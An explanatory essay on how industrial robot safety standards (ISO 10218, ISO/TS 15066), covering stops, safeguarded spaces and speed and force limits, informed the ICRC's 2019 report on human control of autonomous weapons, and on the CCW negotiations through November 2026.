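# Industrial robot safety standards as a model for human control of autonomous weapons

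## The robot standard, the weapons debate and the report that linked them

In August 2019 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that works to protect people in armed conflict, published *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, a 28-page report on how people can keep control of weapons that find and attack targets by themselves. For part of the answer, the ICRC looked at civilian machines that already work without a person directly operating them. One was the industrial robot, the programmable arm that welds, assembles and moves parts in factories, and a footnote in the report cites a safety standard for these robots.

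That standard is the American edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. It deals with the fairly narrow problem of keeping a strong, fast machine from injuring the workers around it. Engineers solve this with fences, automatic stops and, where people and robots share a space, limits on speed and force. The ICRC drew on rules of this kind, and on rules for aircraft autopilots and self-driving cars, to argue that states should limit autonomy in weapons.

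### The weapons debate

Besides its relief work, the ICRC helps to develop and promote international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which has the Geneva Conventions at its core. This role explains its interest in weapons technology. Its main worry about autonomous weapons is that people will lose control over the use of force. That could harm civilians, make it hard for commanders to obey the law, and leave nobody properly accountable for a decision to kill.

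States discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. The talks involve 128 countries, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), and a Group of Governmental Experts has met in Geneva on the subject. By the time of the ICRC's report, the CCW states had agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, but not on how much control over the weapon that responsibility requires. The ICRC wanted them to specify the type and degree of control.

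The question behind the 2019 report is still open. A week-long CCW conference ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to NPR's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Around 100 countries had backed binding rules on a short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). Three days before the conference ended, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) warned governments to act now to preserve "meaningful human control".

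The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and attacking includes any use of force against it. The ICRC calls these two tasks the weapon's "critical functions", and only they determine whether a weapon counts as autonomous. A drone that flies and navigates by itself does not count if a person, however far away, selects the target and fires. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, so a weapon with very crude electronics counts if the electronics select and attack the target. Existing autonomous weapons generally run on simple, fixed rules.

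The practical difference is what the user knows at launch. Someone who fires a missile at a chosen building knows what it is meant to hit, and where and when, even if the missile takes a while to arrive. The user of an autonomous weapon switches it on without knowing which object it will strike, or exactly when and where, because it attacks when its sensors detect something that matches a general target profile.

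Air defence systems are one existing type of autonomous weapon, used to protect ships, bases and territory against incoming missiles, rockets, mortar rounds, aircraft and drones. In autonomous mode, the sensors detect an approaching object, and the control software fires if the object's speed and trajectory fall within set ranges. Anti-radar loitering weapons are a cross between a missile and a drone. They wait in the air until they detect a radio signal that matches a pre-programmed radar signature, then fly towards the radar and detonate.

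The ICRC quotes a 2017 count by Boulanin and Verbruggen of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which is not presented as complete. They found 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 49 met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. In another 50, the software only recognised targets, and a human operator decided whether to attack. The ICRC added that an operator supervised almost all the autonomous weapons in use in 2019 and could step in, and that none attacked people directly without human authorisation. Some countries had "sentry" weapons at borders that picked out human targets autonomously, but these fall outside the definition because a person had to approve the shot.

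Designers can add autonomy in targeting to any weapon system, so autonomous weapons are not a separate class of hardware. The ICRC recognized that a software upgrade might be enough to turn a remote-controlled weapon into an autonomous one.

### The robot standard

Industrial robots are far more numerous. Companies had deployed more than 4.2 million of them worldwide by 2023, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes the international safety standards for these robots. The standards are voluntary, and technical committees write them. Robot makers, installers, safety regulators, employers and trade unions could all help draft ISO 10218.

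The standard has two parts because a robot's maker generally does not supply factories with a finished machine. The maker supplies an arm and its controller, without a tool or a task, so Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics* (2025), which is for manufacturers, treats the robot as "partly completed machinery". Part 2 is for integrators, the firms that fit the arm with a gripper or a welding torch, program its job and install it in a robot cell with the other machinery and the safeguards.

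Much of the danger depends on what the integrator does. In Part 2, ISO gives the example of one robot that handles something small and harmful, like a hot metal bolt, and another that handles something large and harmless, like a box of paper tissues. Both robots do the same kind of job, but the risks differ, and nobody could tell that from the arm alone. Integrators therefore have to assess the risks of each installation separately.

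The standard is partly American in origin, which matters for the ICRC's footnote. ISO's first version, *Manipulating industrial robots* (1992), was a single guidance document. *New 2012 Edition of ANSI/RIA R15.06 About to be Approved* (Fryman, 2012) describes how it was revised. Fryman was director of standards development at the Robotic Industries Association (RIA), then the trade group for the North American robot industry. According to Fryman, the drafters started from the 1999 US standard, R15.06, and divided it into one part for the robot manufacturer and another for integration, installation and use. ISO published Part 1 in 2006, then Part 2 and a revised Part 1 in 2011. The US then adopted the international text as its national standard, so a robot system built in one country could move to another and still comply.

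In 2016 ISO added a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, for collaborative applications, in which people and the moving robot may share a space. The current editions of ISO 10218, published in February 2025, absorbed most of that specification, mainly into Part 2. ISO reasoned that collaboration is a property of the whole application, so nobody can certify an arm as safe to work beside without knowing what it will hold and do. The new editions drop the term "collaborative robot" for the same reason. They also add cybersecurity requirements and spell out what earlier editions left implicit about the dependability of safety controls. According to ANSI, Part 1 grew from 50 pages to 95, and Part 2 from 72 to 223.

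None of this applies to weapons. ISO excludes law enforcement and military uses from the scope of Part 1, along with underwater, space and medical robots. Part 2 has the same exclusions. Both parts are also written for industrial workplaces where the people present are working adults. Part 1 describes the public as excluded from such workplaces, and Part 2, a little more loosely, as "excluded or restricted from access".

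ISO has excluded military robots since the first edition of Part 1, *Robots for industrial environments* (2006), but that edition added that its safety principles might also apply to the robots it excluded. The 2011 edition, which was in force when the ICRC went looking for lessons in 2019, kept both the exclusion and the allowance. The scope text of the 2025 edition keeps only the exclusion.

### The round table and the report

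The report grew out of a meeting in Geneva on 7 and 8 June 2018, where the ICRC brought together fourteen outside experts to discuss the technical side of human control. Eleven came from universities and research institutes in nine countries, or from the AI company DeepMind. The other three were India's representative to the Conference on Disarmament and one person each from the UN's disarmament office and its disarmament research institute. None of the fourteen listed an affiliation with a robot manufacturer or a standards body.

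Neil Davison, of the ICRC's Arms Unit, prepared the report. It combines a summary of the two-day meeting with additional research, and its conclusions are the ICRC's own, which the participants do not necessarily share. The passage on industrial robots doesn't indicate whether the safety standard was discussed at the meeting or came from the later research, so the comparison can't be taken as the joint view of the fourteen roboticists and AI researchers who took part.

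Most of the report concerns human supervision, predictability, machine learning and computer vision. It discusses industrial robots in only two paragraphs, in a late section on civilian standards that also covers aircraft and, at greater length, road vehicles. The specific rules in those paragraphs, such as the emergency stop and the barriers around the robot, come from what the ICRC describes as a US robotics association standard. The footnote cites it as ANSI/RIA R15.06-2012, dated 28 March 2013.

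Fryman had been anticipating the adoption of this national standard. ISHN's *ANSI/RIA R15.06-2012* gives the same approval date and describes the standard as a national adoption of both parts of ISO 10218. The trade group's announcement, RIA's *New Robot Safety Standard Approved* (2013), likewise presents it as harmonised with ISO 10218:2011. The ICRC does not cite ISO 10218 by number. Its closest reference is a neighbouring footnote that cites the web catalogue of ISO's robotics committee to support a general sentence about protecting workers in factories and warehouses.

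Saying that the ICRC used ISO 10218 is therefore right in substance, but it doesn't show which edition the ICRC used. The American text of 2012 carries the international rules of 2011. It predates ISO/TS 15066, the specification for robots and people in a shared space. The two paragraphs on robots do not cite that specification separately, although it had been out for three years. The RIA has since become part of the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), which replaced the American edition on 29 October 2025 with one that presents both 2025 parts of ISO 10218 in full.

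The diplomats received even less detail about industrial robots. The ICRC submitted a three-page summary to the CCW expert group as a working paper dated 20 August 2019, the first day of a two-day session. It mentions industrial robots in one sentence, alongside aircraft autopilots and self-driving cars. In that sentence, the ICRC calls it "significant" that industry standards for such machines set stringent requirements for human supervision and intervention, predictability and reliability, and operational constraints, meaning limits on where, when and for what purpose a system may operate. The working paper names no robot standard and describes none of the safeguards.

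## How robot standards keep people from harm

### Risk assessment and the order of safeguards

Before choosing a fence or a sensor, the integrator has to carry out a risk assessment, which means going through every task people will do around the robot, working out how each one could hurt somebody, and judging how severe and how likely the injury would be. Even a robot that nobody approaches during normal production needs people to program, clean and repair it. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 leaves the method to ISO 12100, the general standard on machinery risk, and concentrates on what the integrator must consider. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the old and new editions and found that the list of tasks in Part 2 had grown from 10 to 22 and now runs from commissioning to disposal.

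ISO 12100 also sets an order of preference for reducing risks. The designer first tries to remove the hazard, for example with a lighter arm, rounded edges or a weaker motor. Guards and sensors come next, for hazards that remain. Instructions and warning signs come last and cover only the remaining risk, so an integrator can't leave a crushing point within reach and put up a sign instead. A rounded edge always works, but someone can remove a guard, and a worker can miss or ignore a warning.

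### The safeguarded space and the two stops

Most industrial robots are too strong and fast to make harmless by design, so their safety depends largely on keeping people away from them. The integrator first restricts where the arm can go, using mechanical stops or software limits, and then installs guards or sensors around that area so that nobody is exposed to the robot's hazards. The protected area is called the safeguarded space.

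Nelson Shea (2025) points out in *Warning! Explicit Content* that laser scanners, light curtains and the robot's own safety functions can protect a safeguarded space without a fence. Nelson Shea chaired the ISO working group on industrial robot safety and works for Universal Robots, which makes cobots, robots built to work near people. A light curtain is a row of beams that detects anyone who walks through it. Since it can't hold a person back, it has to be far enough from the robot for the arm to stop before the person reaches it.

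When someone breaks the beams or opens a gate in the fence, the safeguard triggers a protective stop without anyone having to notice the danger or decide anything. In some cells this happens in every work cycle, for instance each time a worker reaches in to load a part.

An emergency stop relies on a person to notice a problem and press a button, which is usually red and within easy reach. It overrides the robot's other controls and should rarely be needed. Under the general rules for machinery, the emergency stop backs up other safeguards and can't replace them. An integrator can't install a button instead of guarding the robot, because a fast arm can hit someone before anyone can react.

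The robot also has to stay stopped. A worker might still be inside the cell when the gate closes, so ISO requires measures against unexpected restarts, and somebody normally has to reset the system deliberately. A raised arm can also fall when the power goes off. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition of Part 1 requires the arm to hold a safe position if the power fails.

Programmers sometimes have to stand near a moving robot to teach it a task. They switch it to a manual mode with a top speed of 250 mm/s and hold a three-position switch called an enabling device. The robot moves only while they keep the switch in the middle position. It stops if they let go or squeeze hard, because a frightened person may do either.

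### How dependable the safeguards must be

A light curtain is useless if the circuit behind it has failed. ISO therefore sets requirements for safety functions, the control functions whose failure would raise the risk of injury, such as the protective stop and the monitoring that keeps a robot below its speed limit. According to Nelson Shea, the 2011 edition of Part 1 required just a few safety functions, and the 2025 edition requires more than 20.

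Engineers grade the dependability of a safety function by its performance level, from "a" to "e", as defined in another machinery standard, ISO 13849-1. The required level rises with the severity of the possible injury, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and how hard it is to avoid. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the function unable to protect people. At level d, the function must average less than one such failure per million hours of operation, or about 114 years of continuous operation. Designers usually reach this level with two channels that check each other, so that a single broken part does not disable the safeguard.

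The 2011 edition generally required level d. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of Part 1 keeps level d for most robots but accepts level b for small ones. A robot qualifies for level b only if its arm weighs no more than 10 kg, pushes with no more than 50 N and moves no faster than 250 mm/s.

The performance level covers only the safety function, so a robot that welds badly can still have a level d protective stop. Even a high level protects people only if somebody has set the function correctly, which is harder to guarantee now that many limits exist only in software. The 2025 edition requires checksums, which reveal whether anyone has altered the settings, and an assessment of whether an intruder could reach the controls over a network.

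### Speed and separation monitoring

ISO describes three methods for collaborative applications, where people share the robot's space. In hand-guided control, the operator leads the arm by hand. The other two limit the robot's speed based on calculations.

Speed and separation monitoring aims to prevent contact altogether. Sensors measure the distance between the person and the robot, and the controller slows the robot so that it can always come to rest before they meet. The available distance has to cover everything that happens between the moment the robot should start to stop and the moment it stands still:

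d = v_h(T + v/a) + vT + v²/2a + C

Here d is the current distance and v is the speed at which the robot is approaching the person. The person walks towards the robot at speed v_h. T is the time the system takes to react, and a is the robot's braking rate. The first term is how far the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes. The second and third are the robot's own travel, first at full speed while the system reacts and then while braking. C is a safety margin that absorbs errors in the estimate. Solving for v gives the fastest permitted speed:

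v = √(v_h² + (aT)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT − v_h

In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) used this rule as the baseline for tests with a Universal Robots arm. They assumed that the person walks straight at the robot at 1.6 m/s, the system reacts in 0.15 seconds, the robot brakes at 2.5 m/s² and the margin is 0.25 m. With those values, the distance divides as follows (rounded figures).

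| Distance to person | Permitted robot speed | Person's travel | Robot's travel while reacting | Robot's travel while braking | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.02 m/s | 0.89 m | 0.15 m | 0.21 m | 0.25 m |
| 1.0 m | 0.56 m/s | 0.60 m | 0.08 m | 0.06 m | 0.25 m |
| 0.49 m | 0 | 0.24 m | 0 | 0 | 0.25 m |

The person's walking takes up more of the distance between them than the robot's movement does. When they are 1.5 m apart, the robot needs 0.56 seconds to stop, and the person walks 0.89 m in that time. When they are 0.49 m apart, the margin and the distance the person walks during the reaction time take up the whole gap, so the robot must already have stopped.

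The rule is cautious because it assumes that the person keeps walking steadily towards the robot until the robot has stopped. This slows production a lot. Parma and colleagues tested the rule as a baseline in a simulation of a little over four hours, using recorded human movements. The robot averaged 15% of its planned speed and completed its task 41 times. With a controller that predicted the person's movement from their acceleration and let the arm swerve, it completed the task 994 times but strayed far from its planned path. A swerving arm can hit other equipment or confuse the person beside it.

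### Power and force limiting

Power and force limiting lets the robot touch people but limits how hard. It suits jobs where a person and a robot work so closely that they are bound to bump into each other. ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification for collaborative applications, gives a maximum force and pressure for each part of the body. The pressure limit is needed because a narrow edge can hurt someone at a force that would be harmless from a flat surface.

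A robot's speed is easier to control than the force of a collision, so the specification converts one into the other. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, set out the steps. The body part is modelled as a spring, and all the energy of the collision goes into compressing it:

E = F²/2k = ½μv²

E is the energy transferred to the body part. F is the maximum force allowed on it, and k is its stiffness. The relative speed of the robot and the body part is v. The reduced mass, μ, combines the effective mass of the body part, m_H, with that of the robot, m_R, by the rule 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R. For the robot, the specification takes half the mass of the moving parts plus the whole payload. Rearranging gives the speed limit:

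v = F/√(μk)

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's values for the chest: a maximum force of 140 N, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and an effective mass of 40 kg. The force limit applies to sustained pressing, and a brief knock may reach twice that, 280 N. If a robot has 20 kg of moving parts and carries 5 kg, its effective mass is 15 kg. The reduced mass of the robot and chest is then 10.9 kg, and the robot may approach the chest at up to 0.54 m/s. A collision at that speed would transfer about 1.6 joules.

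Benzi and colleagues consider this model severely conservative. In a real collision the two bodies usually bounce apart somewhat, so less energy goes into the person than the model assumes. The rule for the robot's mass also doesn't account for the arm's posture or the direction of the blow, and it often overestimates the mass involved.

### Where the force limits come from

The limits in ISO/TS 15066 are meant to keep contact below the onset of pain, which comes well before injury. Some of them come from experiments on volunteers. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* describes a study that Germany's statutory accident insurers funded at the University of Mainz. The researchers pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults, steadily increasing the force until the person felt pain. The 12,047 measurements caused 16 small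 bruises. Pain thresholds varied widely. On the pad of the index finger, the most sensitive tenth of the volunteers felt pain by 35 N, while the least sensitive tenth felt it only above 102 N. DGUV cautions that the results can't readily be applied to people who are ill.

According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske et al., 2022), the Mainz data supplied only the pressure limits. The force limits, including the 140 N for the chest, were estimates from older literature, meant to be used until better data became available.

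To get that data, Behrens and colleagues tested 112 volunteers. For impacts, they swung a padded pendulum at each person, slightly faster each time, until it caused slight pain. They proposed a limit of 110 N for a blow to the chest, where the specification allows 280 N. Using 110 N in the formula would cut the permitted speed in the chest example from 0.54 to 0.21 m/s. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* also reports that pain began below the specification's limits. The size of the gap is uncertain, though. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, a trial with 37 volunteers, found that results varied considerably between studies because each used different contact conditions.

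Even a well-measured limit would still allow some pain. Behrens and colleagues set theirs at the 75th percentile of pain thresholds, following the specification's pressure limits, so three people in four would feel some pain at the limit. Early findings suggest that bruising and swelling start at roughly three times the force that first causes pain, so the limits look reasonable as protection against injury.

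### One specification, two speeds

Integrators can also interpret the same specification differently. ISO/TS 15066 sets limits for transient contact, in which the body part can recoil and the force is brief, and stricter limits for quasi-static contact, in which the body part is trapped and the force lasts. Many cobots pull back as soon as they detect a collision. If such a robot pins a hand against a table for a fraction of a second, the hand is trapped but the force is brief, so the contact fits neither description.

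Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, calculated speed limits for a Universal Robots UR10e. If the integrator treats the contact as transient and uses the mass of a free hand, 0.6 kg, the robot may move at 1.25 m/s. But a trapped hand can't move out of the way, so it behaves as if it were extremely heavy, and the limit falls to 0.28 m/s.

They did not test the faster speed because they expected the force to exceed the 500 N their measuring device could take. At the slower speed, they measured up to 316 N from the UR10e and up to 427 N from another maker's robot. The brief-contact limit for a hand is 280 N, so even the cautious reading of the formula allowed too much force. For the back and shoulders, the formula mostly predicted more force than they measured. The formula is therefore conservative for some collisions but unsafe for others, including those that trap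 a hand.

Kirschner and colleagues concluded that integrators should measure the forces of such collisions instead of calculating them. They estimated that the measurements would take a little over five hours for three contact points and two body parts, and the integrator would have to repeat them whenever the cell changed. The 2025 edition of Part 2 nevertheless requires measurement of contact forces and pressures, according to Hartmann and colleagues.

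### From the robot to the application

These calculations support ISO's reason for dropping the term "collaborative robot". If the robot in the chest example carried another 5 kg, its permitted speed would drop from 0.54 to 0.48 m/s. If it held a part with a narrow edge, the pressure limit might require it to move even more slowly. A manufacturer can build force limiting into an arm, but ISO allows only the finished application to be validated as collaborative, and the integrator is responsible for that validation.

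In the new edition, the annex on separation distance is normative, so anyone who claims to comply with the standard must follow it. The annex with the contact limits for each part of the body is informative, which formally makes it guidance, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that the main text refers integrators to those limits, so they can hardly ignore them. This difference fits the evidence, because an engineer can measure a robot's reaction time and braking distance on the machine itself, while researchers still disagree about how hard a robot can hit someone's chest before it hurts.

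## What the ICRC report took from civilian robotics

The ICRC's 2019 report contains none of these calculations. The ICRC wanted to establish what people must know about a machine, and be able to do to it, to count as controlling it. It built its answer from a few general concepts and used civilian standards to support them.

### Reliable weapons with unpredictable results

The ICRC distinguishes reliability from predictability, which people often treat as the same property. Reliability is how consistently a system works as intended, without failures. Predictability is knowledge of how the system will behave in a particular situation. A system is broadly predictable if its user knows what outcome will follow from using it, and narrowly predictable if the user knows the process by which it carries out its task.

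An anti-personnel landmine can be reliable and narrowly predictable without being broadly predictable. The soldier who lays a well-made mine knows that it will detonate whenever something heavy enough presses on it, but not who will step on it or when. The ICRC attributes the severe harm that mines have done to civilians to this uncertainty. That harm led to the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. In a manual that the ICRC quotes, the US Department of Defense accepts that mines may count as "rudimentary autonomous weapons".

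An anti-radar loitering weapon, which waits in the air for a radar signal, has the same problem. Even if it detects the right signal every time and never attacks anything else, the user doesn't know which radar it will hit, where or when it will strike, or whether civilians will be nearby.

Better engineering, such as a more accurate sensor, makes the loitering weapon more reliable, but the user still can't name the target at launch. That is a legal problem as well as a practical one. Neil Davison, who prepared the 2019 report, had explained why in a chapter for a 2017 collection from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Under the law of armed conflict, a commander must tell military targets from civilians, judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and call off the attack if circumstances change. A commander using an autonomous weapon has to judge whether an attack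 will be lawful before knowing exactly where and when it will happen.

Machine learning can also remove narrow predictability. Most existing autonomous weapons follow rules that programmers wrote, but a machine-learning system builds its own model from data, and often nobody can explain how it reached a particular result. In reinforcement learning, the developer sets a goal and the software learns by trial and error how to reach it. The ICRC compares this to a drop of water landing on top of an unfamiliar mountain. The drop will presumably end up in the lake below, but nobody can predict its route or what will happen on the way.

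### Limits on task, place and time

According to the ICRC, a machine's predictability depends on its design, how complicated its task is, and where it works, so a machine that behaves predictably in one place may not do so in another. An aircraft autopilot is easier to make predictable than a self-driving car, partly because there is less to deal with in the sky than on a street.

People can therefore make the outcome more predictable without changing the machine, by limiting what it does, where and for how long. The shorter the period of operation, the less the surroundings can change. Armed forces already restrict most autonomous weapons in this way. They use them mainly to shoot down incoming projectiles, often at sea or around military bases, where there are fewer civilians. They usually switch on the autonomous mode only for limited periods, and the great majority of the weapons stay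 in one place.

Testing can't replace these limits. Engineers can't test a system in every situation it might meet, or even work out what share of those situations they have tested, so they can only estimate how it will perform. The ICRC's example is a self-driving car whose software labels something "94% pedestrian". It is hard to say whether the figure ought to be 99.9%, and just as hard to be sure that a system has reached it.

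War adds an enemy who is trying to cause mistakes. Researchers have put small stickers on a stop sign and made image-recognition software misclassify it as a speed limit sign. Most people on a city street don't want to fool a car, but an army would have to assume that its opponent was constantly trying to fool its weapons.

Even tight constraints leave some unpredictability, because something in the surroundings still triggers the attack. The ICRC doubted that anyone could use autonomous weapons lawfully "in all but the narrowest of scenarios and the simplest of environments".

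### What a supervisor needs

Operational constraints are mostly set before the weapon is activated. Human-on-the-loop supervision, in which the system acts by itself while a person watches, gives people some control afterwards. According to the ICRC, this supervision works only if the operator has situational awareness (a continuous understanding of what the system is doing and what is happening around it), enough time to intervene, and a means of doing so, such as a permanent communication link or a physical switch.

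The ICRC calls supervision, with the ability to intervene and deactivate, an absolute minimum for autonomous weapons, but "no panacea", because operators may trust the machine too much (automation bias) or not know what state it is in when they have to take over. They may also treat the machine as a legitimate authority and shift responsibility onto it, an effect known as the moral buffer.

Even an alert operator may intervene too late. Air defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before anyone could deactivate them, a point for which the ICRC cites a study of the American Patriot missile system. Taking over from an automated system can also be dangerous. The ICRC cites an article on Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots failed to understand what the aircraft was doing.

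Designers of safety-critical civilian machines generally include an emergency stop, which the ICRC calls a "big red button", but stopping isn't always safe. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a car that stops suddenly on a busy motorway may cause a crash. For cases where nobody can safely intervene, designers can add a fail-safe that shuts the system down automatically when it malfunctions or encounters unfamiliar surroundings, although an automatic stop on a motorway is as dangerous as a manual one.

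The ICRC therefore considers it most effective for a person to keep direct control over selecting and attacking targets, even if the machine flies or navigates by itself. For weapons that select their own targets, it suggests a safeguard that always alerts the operator and gives them enough time to intervene or authorise the attack before it begins.

### The two paragraphs on industrial robots

The ICRC had made most of its argument before it turned to civilian standards. It reports the US robot standard's rules for the manual emergency stop, which must also cut power to the moving parts, and for limiting the robot's movement and guarding the area around it. If the arm loses power, it must not drop a load that could hurt anyone. If someone enters the safeguarded space while the robot is working autonomously, the robot must make what the ICRC calls an "emergency stop".

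ISO calls this last function a protective stop, and the ICRC's wording blurs the difference between automatic and manual stops. The report separates human intervention from automatic fail-safes elsewhere, so this looks like a slip in vocabulary. It still matters in a report about human control, because a diplomat who read only this passage could easily overestimate how much factories rely on people pressing buttons.

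In the second paragraph, the ICRC lists cobots' automatic stops and their limits on speed and force, but it gives no numbers and does not explain how the limits are set. It adds that some robots always take the same route, which also reduces the risk to workers.

The ICRC also applies its argument about predictability to industrial robots. An industrial robot repeats the same task, so its movements are highly predictable, but the consequences are less so because people may get in its way. Landmines have a more serious version of this problem. A fence makes the consequences more predictable by keeping people out, without requiring a more sophisticated robot.

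Earlier in the report, however, the ICRC uses the industrial robot as an example of a machine that roboticists sometimes call "automatic", because it performs fixed actions whatever happens around it. The ICRC then uses "autonomous" for systems that interact with their environment. A basic welding robot barely fits that description, although the sensors that stop it when someone walks in respond to the environment.

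Industrial robots are only part of the ICRC report's civilian evidence. The table lists the main rules the report cites, grouped under the ICRC's three headings for human control.

| Heading | Industrial robots | Aircraft autopilots | Self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision and deactivation | Manual emergency stop; automatic stop when a person enters | Quick disengagement control for each pilot | Test driver who can take over; automatic fallback to a low-risk state |
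| Predictability and reliability | No specific rule | Catastrophic failures must be "extremely improbable" | Safety levels for components, based on the risk |
| Operational constraints | Barriers; limits on movement, speed and force | No specific rule | No specific rule |

The robot standard sets the clearest operational constraints. The ICRC draws on the other two industries for reliability, and the aviation rule is especially strict. In that rule, "extremely improbable" means engineers do not expect the failure to happen during the entire working life of all aircraft of one type.

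The robot standard also has strict reliability rules, in the performance levels for safety functions, but the ICRC doesn't mention them. It does remark that many robot standards concentrate on hardware, largely because software reliability is very difficult to verify. The ICRC could usefully have developed this point, since it expected software to be the central element of any future autonomous weapon.

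The ICRC concludes that standards for human control over weapons should be "at least as stringent" as civilian ones. It recognises that civilian standards are meant to prevent harm, while standards for weapons would have to minimise indiscriminate effects and other unintended consequences. The implied reasoning is that an army should take at least as much care with a machine built to destroy things as a factory has to take with a welding robot. The ICRC doesn't explain how to compare the two sets of standards, or which robot rules a weapon would have to match.

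### Where the scheme came from

Very little of this scheme came from the robot standard. The basic definitions of predictability and reliability come from the Oxford English Dictionary. Davison had already applied both to autonomous weapons in his UNODA chapter, where he also cited an ICRC expert meeting of March 2016. The division of predictability into broad and narrow senses isn't in that chapter. It may have come from the June 2018 round table or the research that followed, but the ICRC cites no source for it.

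The three headings also predate the report. The ICRC attributes them to its working paper *The Element of Human Control*, which it submitted to the CCW states on 20 November 2018. That was five months after the round table, so, going by the dates alone, the roboticists could have inspired them.

The ICRC's key elements of human control predate the round table, at least in substance. In November 2017, seven months earlier, the ICRC told the first meeting of the CCW's expert group that these elements were predictability, human supervision with the ability to intervene, and operational restrictions on tasks, types of target, environment, time frame and movement (*Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*). The statement did not list reliability, but Davison paired it with predictability in his chapter the same month. In April 2018 the ICRC raised both as difficulties for the legal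 review of new weapons, according to *Towards limits on autonomy in weapon systems*.

The ICRC's approach to human control originally came from the law and existing weapons. In his UNODA chapter, Davison asked how commanders could still make the legal judgments required of them when using an autonomous weapon. He then looked at missile and rocket defence systems, which armed forces already controlled by limiting the targets, area and time of operation and by keeping an operator who could switch the weapon off. The constraints in the 2019 report that resemble a robot's fence came from these air defence systems.

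The ICRC's account of supervision draws more on civilian robotics, but none of the material comes from a factory safety standard. The report cites a robotics handbook and research on how operators work with automated systems. It also gives the example of robots in space and the deep sea, which have to act by themselves because signals from their operators arrive late.

The ICRC openly concludes that civilian experience will "reinforce and expand" some of its existing views. The robot standard reinforces them by showing that engineers in another field, working on a different problem, also restrict where a dangerous machine may operate and require a way to stop it. That makes the ICRC's demands look less unusual, but the case for them would be much the same without the report's two paragraphs on the standard.

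### From the report to the 2026 Review Conference

The ideas from civilian robotics stayed in use after the comparison itself was dropped. In June 2020, Davison and three co-authors published a joint report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) that grouped the controls into limits on the weapon, control over the environment, and human supervision. Controlling the environment can mean keeping civilians out of the area where the weapon operates, which is similar to a safeguarded space.

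In 2021 the ICRC adopted a formal position, reprinted in ICRC (2022), that turned most of the 2019 scheme into proposals for law. It asked states to ban autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and those that target people, and to regulate the rest. The proposed rules would limit the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which armed forces may use the weapons, for example only where there are no civilians. They would also require effective supervision and timely intervention and deactivation.

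Much of what the report took from civilian robotics was also in the CCW's draft text by summer 2026. The draft would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. It would also require weapons to be predictable, reliable and tested in realistic and varied conditions. A separate provision sets out practical measures for human judgement and control. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) reviews the draft and urges states to keep all of these provisions.

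The ICRC was less satisfied with what the draft left out. Negotiators had removed a rule that limited autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers. The bus may be a lawful target while they are aboard, but unlike a tank, it could be back in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. The draft also contained no ban on weapons that target people.

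The ICRC cites no civilian safety standard in this paper, for robots or anything else. It defends predictability as a way to put the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice, which is closer to Davison's 2017 argument than to the comparison with factories.

The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript (2026). The ICRC had hoped the Review Conference in November would use the text to open treaty negotiations in 2027. It repeated its appeal during the conference, but a decision required every party's agreement. Talks on a negotiating mandate collapsed over Russian objections shortly before 5 a.m. on the last day, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting.

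The states adopted a weaker mandate, to "elaborate" an instrument, but it still goes slightly further than the experts' previous task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument" (CCW 2025). The experts are also to recommend whether the text should be legally binding, according to the Japanese-language report 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

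## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

### Judging the use as well as the machine

ISO and the ICRC agree that nobody can judge a machine's safety from the machine alone. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the part of the standard for integrators, has requirements for the layout of the cell, the tool on the arm, fire risks and the flow of materials, because any of these can make a harmless arm dangerous. Similarly, an air defence system that poses little risk to civilians on the open sea could be very dangerous next to an airport, even with the same hardware and software.

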